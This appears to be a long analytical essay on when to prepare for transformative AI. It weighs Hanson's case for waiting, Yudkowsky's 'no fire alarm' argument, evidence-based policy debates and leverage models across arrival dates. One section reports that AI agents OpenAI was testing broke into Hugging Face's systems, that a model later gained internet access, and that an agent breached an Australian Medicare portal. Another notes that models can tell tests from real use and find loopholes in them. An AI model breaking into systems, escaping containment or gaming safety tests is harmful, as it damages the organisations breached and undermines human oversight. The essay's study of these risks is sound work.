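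These delays are invented, but they show why better evidence may not be enough. If the legislature is the slowest part of the process, spotting the danger five months sooner still does not get the law passed in time.

The warning also has to reach the people who can act on it. An AI company may notice a danger in its own systems months before anyone else does, and a regulator can't respond during that time unless someone tells it about the danger.

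### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks warnings about AI will usually come in time. He made the case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) and again in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

Hanson argues that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody knew how advanced AI would be built, who would sell it or how it would fit into the economy. He asks his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 being told to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. He thinks they would know too little to do anything useful, and that founding a research field on nuclear war then would be absurd. In his view, people should build a field shortly before they need it, starting when the time left is roughly the time it takes to build.

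If a field takes ten years to build and the world will need it in ten years, then by Hanson's own rule work should start today. The analogy is an argument against starting centuries early, so it supports waiting only if advanced AI is very far away.

He also argues that resources saved now will buy more work later, but how much more also depends on when transformative AI arrives. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $130 million over a century but to less than $1.3 million over five years.

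Hanson thinks people solve problems best when they have a concrete design in front of them. Engineers look for weaknesses in a nuclear plant by going through a particular plan and asking what would happen if a pipe burst or a strut broke. They can't do much of this with an abstract description. In the 2022 essay, he imagines a taxi company that uses AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the company would soon notice and replace it.

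His last premise is that technology mostly improves in small steps. He cites studies of innovation, the history of locomotives and how citations are spread across academic papers. Even AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, seemed to him in line with earlier progress in computing. If AI also advances in small steps, it should go wrong in small ways before it goes wrong in large ones, much as cars have many minor crashes that engineers can study. People would then see the signs of a problem while they could still fix it.

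Hanson thinks a sudden jump is unlikely, but he accepts that it would change his conclusion. If AI could appear all at once, already beyond anyone's influence, people could only act beforehand. He gives the example of a jump that is two centuries away on average but could come in any year. The chance of it coming next year would be half a percent, which he says is high enough to justify doing something.

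He still thinks some people should work on the problem, because some must know enough about it to keep asking whether the time has come. He suggests that between a dozen and a hundred might be enough. He also suggests that it might be time to set up a tracking system to show when people should start. He worries partly that too many early alarms would leave the public unwilling to believe a later one.

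### How Hanson's forecast has fared

In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He based this partly on asking experienced researchers how far their own specialties had come in 20 years, which he trusted more than asking them for a date. He also offered to bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty.

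This forecast of a century now looks much too long, although seven years isn't enough time to prove it wrong. Even the cautious experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel think AGI will probably arrive before 2100. A graph in Toby Ord's essay for Forethought shows the average forecast on Metaculus falling from about 50 years to about 5 within five years.

Hanson's view that progress would come in small steps has held up better, but small steps can come quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on evidence published before December 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If that figure is comparable with the 3.1 hours that METR measured in May 2026, the length of these tasks grew about sixfold in roughly half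 a year, without any single large jump.

Hanson's argument has a gap because he infers from gradual progress that there will be time to respond. Gradual progress makes some warning likely, but how long the warning lasts depends on how fast the progress is. A legislature needs months or years to respond, so ten small warnings would not help it if they all arrived within one session.

A reply to the 2022 essay, posted under *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* on the forum LessWrong, notes that many people who expect gradual progress, including Christiano, still worry that AI systems could seize power. Hanson asked why anyone who rejects the idea of a sudden jump would still want early work on controlling AI. Part of the answer is that failures that look manageable one at a time may be hard to manage when they come close together, or when the systems have learned to hide them.

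Hanson's other premises now support acting sooner than he expected. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that he had no objection to Christiano's research strategy if the techniques then in use would lead to broadly human-level AI within 20 years. Ord's median date for transformative AI falls within those 20 years, and the concrete systems that Hanson wanted researchers to wait for now exist.

### Why there may be no fire alarm

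Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that waiting for a clear sign means waiting until it is too late. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who put students in a room to fill out a questionnaire and then let in smoke. Of eight groups of three, five did not report the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

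Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. But when an alarm rings, everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicts that there will be signs that AGI is coming, each of which reasonable people will be able to explain away, but nothing that works like a fire alarm.

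One of his reasons is that experts have been badly wrong about technology that was nearly ready, even when they were about to build it themselves. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. People outside those projects knew even less. The date a technology arrives depends on what the best-informed team in the world can do, and most experts aren't on that team.

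Researchers also tend to judge how far away transformative AI is by how hard the work feels with their current tools. Yudkowsky estimates that one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do about five years earlier. Work at the frontier will always feel hard to the people doing it, so that feeling is weak evidence of how much work is left.

These examples show that an expert's sense that an invention is far off is poor evidence that it is, but they do not show that it is near. Yudkowsky chose cases in which the invention came soon, and he acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when the answer was decades. A late arrival would not refute his argument, which is about whether a dependable signal exists.

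Nine years later, his prediction has turned out partly right. He expected leading scientists to accept that AGI was near only once AI impressed them in conversation, by which time it would already be AGI. AI has long since impressed them in conversation, and experts still disagree about whether AGI is already here or decades away. But he was too pessimistic about embarrassment. He thought it would become acceptable to say that AGI was ten years off only very shortly before it arrived, if at all. By 2025 Amodei was openly predicting it within two years, and many serious people agreed with him. Fear of looking foolish is now a much smaller obstacle, though it was not the only one.

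Yudkowsky also doubts that people would respond well to a warning sign if one came. His "law of continued failure" says that an institution that has ignored one obvious problem is unlikely to handle the next one well, because a competent institution would not have needed the first shock. In his early fundraising, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often postponed again when the time came. He expects the same of people who intend to start work on AI safety once the picture is clearer.

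Hanson and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different signs. Yudkowsky denies that there will be an agreed sign that AGI is about to arrive. Hanson expects visible signs of problems, such as an AI system disobeying its owner. A government may need only signs of problems to set a rule on how companies contain their systems, but a funder who means to spend an endowment just before AGI needs a sign that it is about to arrive.

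### Problems that outlast the warning

Some work may take longer than any plausible warning would allow. In an online exchange with Hanson, the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that the safest ways of making AI share human goals would require answers to hard philosophical questions, which could take a century even if people started at once. If so, starting after a clear ten-year warning would have little hope of success, and the long timeline Hanson relied on would be no reason to wait.

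Dai also disputed the claim that saved resources grow. Money does grow, but he thought AI safety research was short of talented people rather than money, and keeping one researcher off the problem today does not produce two later. Once the danger is obvious, there will probably be plenty of money and too few people who know how to use it, so a saved dollar will do less than one spent today.

Hanson doubted that solving philosophical problems would help much, and expected more from work on real systems once people could see what form they took. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has shown that safe AI requires solving those problems. Dai's point about people is better supported, since training a specialist in either philosophy or data centre inspection takes years, and emergency funding can't shorten that by much.

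Ord objects to waiting because the dates will probably still be uncertain when it is too late to act carefully. He compares officials who carry on as usual to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but acts as if it won't because experts also consider it credible that there will be no eruption. The summary of a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as a common mistake.

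The volcano comparison is an argument against doing nothing, but not against preparing and then waiting. If the volcano usually rumbles for a week before erupting and buses can empty the town within a day, the mayor can buy the buses and leave people in their homes until the rumbling starts, even though nobody knows which year it will erupt.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face a more ordinary form of the same problem, because AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects takes time to collect. Bengio and colleagues, whose report drew on guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), also warned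 that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make some risks impossible to reduce by the time the evidence was strong.

The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI-generated media and on AI's use in hacking as robust, while the evidence on some future dangers still comes from theory, modelling and laboratory studies. Safety tests before release have also become less reliable because more models can now distinguish a test from real use or find loopholes in the test, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. This is a problem for Hanson's argument, which depends on trouble being visible early. A long warning would matter most for loss of control, but the usual ways of detecting risks may give the least warning of it.

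Companies have tried to reduce the dilemma by deciding in advance what they will do if a test gives a worrying result. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so they added safeguards without waiting for proof. They decided quickly because they had already settled most of what they would do. However, Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies keep to these plans.

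Governments have argued more openly about how much evidence they need. In 2024 the governor of California, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, and said that rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". Around the same time, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani called for better understanding of AI's risks, more transparency from developers and monitoring of harm after release in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024). They also wanted governments to require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal policy".

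Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring a high standard of evidence before acting can prevent that evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to keep written records of dangers, because a court might later read them. Some harms are harder to measure than others. A good record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had nine successful launches before it exploded on the tenth. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

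Casper and colleagues respond by distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. *Process* regulation governs how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, protect whistleblowers or report serious incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures and compare seven jurisdictions as of February 2025. Only the European Union then required incident reports, though Brazil had proposed doing so. California has since passed SB 53, which covers incident reports and companies' safety plans.

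Later that year, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) came close to this position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They argue that policy should both follow evidence and help produce it faster, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to look for ways to speed it up. Stanford HAI's summary of the article, *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, adds that policymakers can help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. An official statement of that consensus would be a modest substitute for the alarm Yudkowsky says is missing, because it would let people act without seeming to be the only ones panicking.

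So the two groups largely agree on preparation but still differ over commitment. Casper and colleagues have the stronger argument on reporting rules, which impose little burden compared with a ban and are easier to repeal. But they mainly address the first of the three delays. A government that receives perfect incident reports but has no draft law, no inspectors and no agreement on what would justify acting would still be seven months late, as in the second row of the table above.

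### What happened after the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The months since then give some idea of how long each delay lasts.

Companies and technical investigators reacted within weeks. METR published a brief independent investigation in August. On 18 August, as Axios reported, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. The first fixes were not enough. In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused again. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training ran without live internet access, a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and models needed a review before moving from research to staff use and then to release.

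News of other incidents travelled more slowly. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. In one case, in June, an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to a November report in Information Age. A three-month delay uses up a large part of any warning, and the government could not have recovered that time however skilled its officials were.

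California then sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Filing a suit is quick for a government, but a judgment could take years and would concern the systems of 2026.

National governments mostly talked, and they disagreed about what they had seen. In September, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In October, he set up a task force on AI, according to the Washington Examiner. In November, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, signed a call in Paris,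 promising to share alerts about serious incidents but setting no deadlines, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, Al Jazeera reported. Several of these efforts had other motives, so it is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused.

Hanson could fairly point out that a problem appeared in a real system before it caused a catastrophe, and that engineers then fixed specific weaknesses nobody in 2019 could have described. Yudkowsky could point to the president's remarks and to a second containment failure two months after the first. The speed of the response depended largely on who had to agree. OpenAI could change its training rules on its own authority, but a national law needs a majority that doesn't yet exist, so a warning that gives a company enough time to act can still come too late for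 a legislature.

A rough calculation shows how much then depends on timelines. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the agenda of the new US Congress, which sits from January 2027, six months after the break-in. If Congress then took 18 months to pass a law and gave companies 12 months to comply, the law would take effect in July 2029. Ord's forecast gives only a little over a one-in-ten chance that transformative AI arrives before then. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than the top human experts will have existed for at least 18 months by then, assuming no one deliberately slows development.

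## Whether early arrival deserves more weight than its probability

Ord thinks transformative AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. Many people who work on AI safety would spend much more than a fifth of the available effort preparing for that case. They may agree with Ord about the probability, but they think their work would do more good if AI arrived early than if it arrived late.

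### Probability and leverage

The *leverage* of an arrival date is how much good a unit of effort does if that date is correct. The *decision weight* of a date is its probability multiplied by its leverage.

Suppose a researcher gives early arrival a 20% chance, and expects a year of her work to do six times as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late. Early arrival then has a decision weight of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, and late arrival has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She should aim her work at early arrival even though she thinks it probably won't happen.

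A researcher can give early arrival more weight in her decisions than its probability without believing that it is likely. She would mislead a minister if she told him that transformative AI will probably arrive within five years just because she prepares for that case. The minister's leverage may also differ from hers, since a new law could come too late for an early arrival that her research might still affect.

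In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney gives two reasons why leverage might be higher when AI arrives early. Fewer people will have had the chance to work on the problem by then, so each contributes more. People can also predict how AI will be built next year much better than how it will be built in 2045, so they can choose more useful work.

### Why work counts for more before an early deadline

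Cotton-Barratt (2015), then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the argument about neglect into a formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He started from the fact that nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

Suppose the job might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. Someone who knows nothing more could assign a 25% probability to each tenfold range (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and so on). Raising the total work from 100 to 1,000 researcher-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 also adds 25 points, but takes ten times as much additional work.

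In other words, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work. If *r* is all the relevant work that anyone does before the deadline, and *a* and *k* are constants, then

chance of success = *a* + *k* ln *r*,

and one more unit of work raises the chance by about *k*/*r*. In the example, *k* is about 0.11. An extra researcher-year adds about 0.1 percentage points if the total is 100, but only about 0.001 points if the total is 10,000. An early deadline leaves less time for other people to contribute, so *r* is small and each unit of work counts for more.

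Cotton-Barratt defends the assumption of logarithmic returns in a series of posts on how to prioritise research, but that assumption does not suit every problem. A post from the Global Priorities Project, with which he was affiliated, describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and one repetitive part certain to take 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish that task with less than 1,000 units, so its returns are not even roughly logarithmic.

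This exception matters most for the earliest dates. Under the formula, leverage keeps growing as the deadline gets closer. But if making AI safe takes at least 1,000 researcher-years and the world can complete only 500 before the deadline, one more researcher-year achieves nothing. Anyone who agrees with Wei Dai that safe AI requires answers to hard philosophical questions should therefore think leverage is low if AI arrives in two years.

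### How uncertainty raises the value of work now

The formula also implies that being unsure of the date makes work today more valuable. Suppose researchers do the same amount of work every year, so that *r* is simply the number of years left. If AI is certain to arrive in 20 years, a unit of work today is worth 1/20 = 0.05. If there is instead an even chance that it arrives in 5 years or in 35, the average wait is still 20 years, but the unit is worth

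½ × 1/5 + ½ × 1/35 ≈ 0.114,

which is more than twice as much. Seven-eighths of that value comes from the five-year case.

Uncertainty also makes later work less valuable. If AI is certain to arrive in 20 years, a researcher can wait ten years before doing her unit of work and it still counts for 0.05. If AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 35, her postponed work helps only in the longer case, so its expected value is about 0.014, an eighth of what it would have been today.

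The size of the effect depends on how much work other people do. If ten years' worth of work already exists, uncertainty makes a unit of work today worth only a third more, because *r* is no longer small even with five years left. If the amount of work doubles in each five-year period, starting from nothing, uncertainty makes a unit today worth more than seven times as much.

The convexity argument, named for the way the curve 1/*r* bends, and the theory of option value, in which uncertainty is a reason to wait, can both be right. Option value is about expensive steps that may prove unnecessary and that people can still take later, while the convexity argument is about work that is useful only if it happens before an unknown deadline. A researcher may have good reason to start studying how to contain AI systems now, while a legislature has good reason to hold off on a ban. So the convexity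 argument mainly supports preparation, and it supports commitment only where the commitment is itself the work, as with a researcher's choice of career.

### Two models with different answers

Cotton-Barratt asked whether this effect is big enough to outweigh the low probability of early arrival. He compared an early scenario, in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, with a later one, in which it arrives in the following 50 years. He left out dates beyond that because work done in 2015 would matter less for them.

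His direct-value model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much other people do later. The value of a little extra work on the early scenario, divided by the value of the same amount on the later one, is then the product of three ratios:

(*p*<sub>early</sub> / *p*<sub>later</sub>) × (*n*<sub>early</sub> / *n*<sub>later</sub>) × (*r*<sub>later</sub> / *r*<sub>early</sub>).

Here *p* is the probability of each scenario and *r* is the total work each would receive before its deadline. The middle ratio, *n*, accounts for nearsightedness. Researchers working far ahead of a deadline waste some effort on the wrong questions, and probably waste less when the deadline is close.

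His growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work today breeds more work. For example, suppose each researcher trains another every five years. One extra researcher today becomes 16 after 20 years. But the whole field has also grown sixteenfold, so the extra researcher has made it larger by the same percentage as at the start. When success depends on the logarithm of the total, the same percentage increase is worth the same amount whether the deadline is 5 years away or 50. The advantage of a short deadline therefore disappears, and what matters besides probability is *h*, the work already done on each scenario:

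(*p*<sub>early</sub> / *p*<sub>later</sub>) × (*h*<sub>later</sub> / *h*<sub>early</sub>).

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute to estimate the inputs. Eight estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other inputs without discussing it first.

| Input | Median | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival, relative to later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
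| Relevance of today's work to the early scenario, relative to the later one | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the later scenario would receive, relative to the early one | 10 | 1.4–30 |
| Work already done on the later scenario, relative to the early one | 3 | 1–10 |

With the medians, the direct-value model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario is worth more than three times as much as extra work on the later one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so extra work on the later scenario is worth about 1.5 times as much.

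How likely early arrival has to be for the two kinds of work to be equally valuable depends on the model. In the direct-value model, the inputs other than probability multiply to 15, so the break-even point is when early arrival is one-fifteenth as likely as later arrival. If AI must arrive in one period or the other, that is a probability of about 6%. In the growth model, the multiplier is 3 and the break-even probability is 25%. The median researcher's ratio of 0.22 amounts to 18%, which falls between the two.

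Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay in between. The growth model assumes that a field keeps growing exponentially until the deadline, which he considered unrealistic and too favourable to the later scenario. He concluded that work on one scenario is not several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so a very good opportunity in one is often better than an ordinary opportunity in the other. He saw the models as a weak reason to put more effort into early arrival. He also concluded that work on the later scenario does most of its good by attracting more people, so those who do it should choose projects with that in mind.

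Even that conclusion depends on whose estimates one uses. The highest estimates of relevance and total work raise the direct-value multiplier from 15 to 90, which lowers the break-even probability to about 1%. The lowest estimates cut the multiplier to 0.7 and raise the break-even probability to 59%. In the growth model, the break-even probability ranges from 9% to 50%. These extremes may combine different researchers' estimates, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the advice. He also warned that the assumption of logarithmic returns was "doing quite a bit of work".

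The advice also applies only to the next unit of work, because as people put more effort into the early scenario, its *r* grows and its leverage falls. With the median inputs, the direct-value model stops favouring early arrival once total work on it reaches about 3.3 times what it would otherwise have been. A ratio of 3.3 is therefore a reason for a field to shift some of its people, but not all of them.

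Cotton-Barratt also considered whether people would neglect the early scenario if nobody corrected for it. People like close, concrete problems, which should draw them towards it, but they also hate looking silly. If early arrival has a 1% chance, someone who spends 20 years preparing for it has a 99% chance of seeming to have wasted that time. In 2015 he thought the fear of looking silly was probably the stronger influence, but that fear has since faded.

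### What the forecasts of late 2026 change

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wrote that almost everyone thought later arrival was much more likely. If "early" still means within 20 years, now meaning by 2046, that is no longer true.

| Forecast | Early relative to later | Direct-value model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute researchers, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | About 0.7 | About 10 | About 2 |
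| Ord, 2026 | More than 1 | More than 15 | More than 3 |
| Metaculus, 2026 | More than 3 | More than 45 | More than 9 |

The table keeps the 2015 medians for the other inputs and changes only the probabilities, which come from forecasts with different thresholds. The expert panel's forecasts imply roughly a 33% chance of AGI by 2046 and at most 47% over the next 50 years. Even with these cautious figures, work on early arrival ranks higher in both models. The panel's odds may be too low, since Todd found that experts underestimated recent progress.

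However, a 20-year cut-off is no longer very useful. Cotton-Barratt called his choice somewhat arbitrary and picked 20 years because that was roughly where he thought the best strategies diverged. A researcher choosing a project in late 2026 is more likely to wonder whether AI will arrive before or after about 2031. Ord's one-in-five chance that it arrives before then gives a ratio of 0.25, almost the same as the institute's 2015 ratio of 0.22 for 20 years. The two models then disagree again, because 20% is above the 6% break-even and below the 25% one. The expert panel gives well under 20% by 2031. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of AI better than the top experts before 2028, which is already above both break-evens.

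The other inputs also need new estimates for a five-year cut-off. One way to estimate the ratio of total work is to assume that the field has always grown at a steady rate and always will, so that the total work ever done grows at that rate too. At 10% a year, the total after 20 years is about 4 times the total after five. At 25%, it is about 28 times. Most of the institute's guesses in 2015 fell within that range.

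With Ord's odds and no allowance for nearsightedness, work aimed at arrival in five years is then worth between 1 and 7 times as much as work aimed at arrival in 20. This holds only if the growth has outside causes, such as rising public concern. If today's researchers cause the growth by training successors, the advantage disappears, as it does in the growth model.

The amount of work already done may have changed the most. In 2015 the median estimate was that later arrival had received three times as much attention as early arrival. Ord suspects that people in AI safety now put more into early arrival than hedging would justify. If early arrival has already received twice as much work as later arrival, the growth model's multiplier is 0.5 rather than 3, and the break-even probability rises from 25% to 67%. So a shift in opinion towards short timelines raises the probability of early arrival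 in these models, but it also weakens the claim that early arrival is neglected.

### What a rescued future would be worth

Both of Cotton-Barratt's models assume that preventing a catastrophe is worth the same whenever it would have happened. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor, questions this assumption. Preventing an AI takeover does less good if the world is then likely to go wrong in some other way, and the chance of that may depend on when the takeover would have happened.

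MacAskill and Taylor divide the good people can do into two kinds. *Takeover impact* comes from making an AI takeover less likely. It equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value the future would have without a takeover. *Trajectory impact* comes from improving the future if AI does not take over, for example by preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup. It equals the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

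They then compare three dates for the full automation of AI research and development. If it comes by the end of 2027, they expect a leading American company to achieve it first and progress to be very fast afterwards. Governments would have made little use of AI, and no binding treaty would exist. People concerned with safety would have plenty of money but no time to spend most of it.

By 2035, today's level of AI would have had a decade to spread through the economy, and progress after automation would probably be slower. The United States would probably still lead, though perhaps through different companies or a government project. By 2045, China and the United States would be about equally likely to lead, and progress would probably be slower still. People might then have a long time to use AI workers of about human ability for safety work.

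To estimate takeover impact, each author guessed the chance of getting past four further dangers if AI does not take over. They define extreme concentration of power as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all the world's resources. "Good enough values" are values that, after enough careful thought, would lead to a nearly ideal future. The last danger is that people fix their values too early, fall for harmful ideas or fail to compromise with those who want different things.

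| Chance of success (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or compromise | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
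| Resulting value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Each percentage assumes success on the rows above it, and the last row is their product, on a scale where 1 is the best achievable future. A future without a takeover is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. So work aimed at 2027 has to cut the risk of takeover by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to do as much good as work that cuts it by one point in 2035.

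The middle date, 2035, does best because later arrival lowers one risk and raises another. Taylor puts the chance of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% in the 2027 scenario and 10% in 2035, because slower progress gives people time to guard against one. But she puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and she thinks such an advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. On her figures, the total risk of concentration is about 24% in 2027, 20% in 2035 and 27% in 2045.

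Taylor's estimates also imply that a future without a takeover is worth 93% more in 2035 than in 2045, and MacAskill's imply 58% more. Taylor's four percentages for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14, so her 93% should be about 75%. This correction doesn't affect the comparison with 2027.

These estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The authors call the piece a rough research note and describe several of the numbers as "illegible guesses". They initially expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, but by the end they thought that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the 2027 scenario first. They see their figures as less important than their main contribution, which is the idea that people should consider what a rescued future would be worth.

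Events could also change the 29–54% premium. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. If theft raised China's chance of a decisive advantage in the 2027 scenario from 10% to 30% and lowered the American chance by the same amount, Taylor's premium for 2035 would rise from 29% to about 40%. The premium also depends on caring mainly about how good the long-run future is. Someone who mainly wants to stop AI from killing the people now alive has little reason to discount a rescue because the centuries after it might go badly.

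Even if we accept the premium, its effect is small compared with the other uncertainties. If it applied to Cotton-Barratt's two periods, it would raise the break-even probability from 6% to 8–9% in the direct-value model and from 25% to 30–34% in the growth model. The disagreement over how much total work each scenario will receive affects the answer far more.

### Who should aim at which date

How much risk people can remove also depends on when transformative AI arrives. MacAskill and Taylor expect AI takeover to be more likely if timelines are short, which leaves more risk to remove, and they expect governments and other funders to have done less to prevent it by then. Longer timelines give people more time to build money, skills and understanding. The effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field grew, has historically expanded by 10% to 25% a year.

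Forethought therefore gives different advice to different people. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines. If AI arrives soon, people who understand the problem will be in short supply, and they may well be able to reduce risk by the extra 29% to 54%.

Funders should aim closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years, because new organisations take time to start and new researchers take time to train. With slower progress, there might also be a period when funders could pay for large numbers of AIs to do safety research at about human level, which would be much easier than hiring people.

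For trajectory impact, the authors tentatively recommend aiming at long timelines such as 2045. They think AI takeover is less likely on those timelines because society will have had longer to prepare, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. To illustrate with invented figures, if the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% on a 2027 timeline and 80% on a 2045 timeline, the same improvement would be worth a third more on the later one.

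They have two main doubts about this. Current AI systems learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to train them to act on human values, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage. People in AI safety also have close ties to the companies now in the lead, and would lose influence if governments or Chinese companies took the lead. The authors can't tell whether people will be able to improve the future more on long timelines or short ones, so their recommendation rests mainly on the higher chance of avoiding a takeover.

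MacAskill and Taylor deliberately base all this advice on leverage alone and leave out probability. A funder who accepts the November forecast of Lifland and colleagues might give 2027 several times the probability of the years around 2035, which would far outweigh a premium of 29% to 54%. But a higher probability does not make money easier to spend by the end of 2027, which is only about 13 months away. Such a funder might do better to help existing teams, which can use the money at once, than to found new ones.

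In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord agrees that work on short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete, is more neglected, and addresses the period when society is least prepared. But he rejects advising everyone to work only on projects that pay off within a year or two. He would rather have different people specialise in different arrival dates.

### Work that helps on either timeline

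The calculations so far treat work on early arrival as wasted if AI arrives late. A commenter on Ord's 2026 essay disagrees. They expect work aimed at short timelines to carry over fairly well to long ones and usually to do little harm there, but they expect work aimed at long timelines to help less if AI arrives soon. They also give a 25% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and conclude that most people should focus on short timelines.

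Some of Forethought's own examples support the idea that work aimed at early arrival transfers better to late arrival than the reverse. A team that starts on a safety problem because AI may arrive in 2027 can move on to other problems if it doesn't. Outreach to high school students, by contrast, achieves little if AI arrives before they graduate. Backing a candidate for a junior state office in the hope that she will later reach a more powerful one, or building a community of AI safety researchers in China, also achieves little if AI arrives early.

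The answer can change if one kind of work keeps more of its value than the other when its target date is wrong. Suppose early-focused work keeps half its value if AI arrives late, while late-focused work keeps only a tenth if AI arrives early. If *E* and *L* are the decision weights of early and late arrival, early-focused work is worth *E* + 0.5*L* and late-focused work is worth *L* + 0.1*E*, so early-focused work is better when *E* is more than about 0.56 times *L*. With Cotton-Barratt's medians, *E* is 0.66 times *L* in the growth model, so early-focused work is now better even there. The break-even probability of early arrival falls from 25% to about 16% in that model, and from 6% to under 4% in the direct-value model.

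These transfer rates are invented, and they surely differ between projects. Methods for catching an AI agent that disobeys its instructions will probably remain useful for years, but a plan built around one company's staff and computers may not. MacAskill and Taylor add that some work for long timelines has to begin now, because people can't make up the lost years later. If a research community needs 15 years to grow, starting in five years instead of today would delay it from 2041 to 2046.

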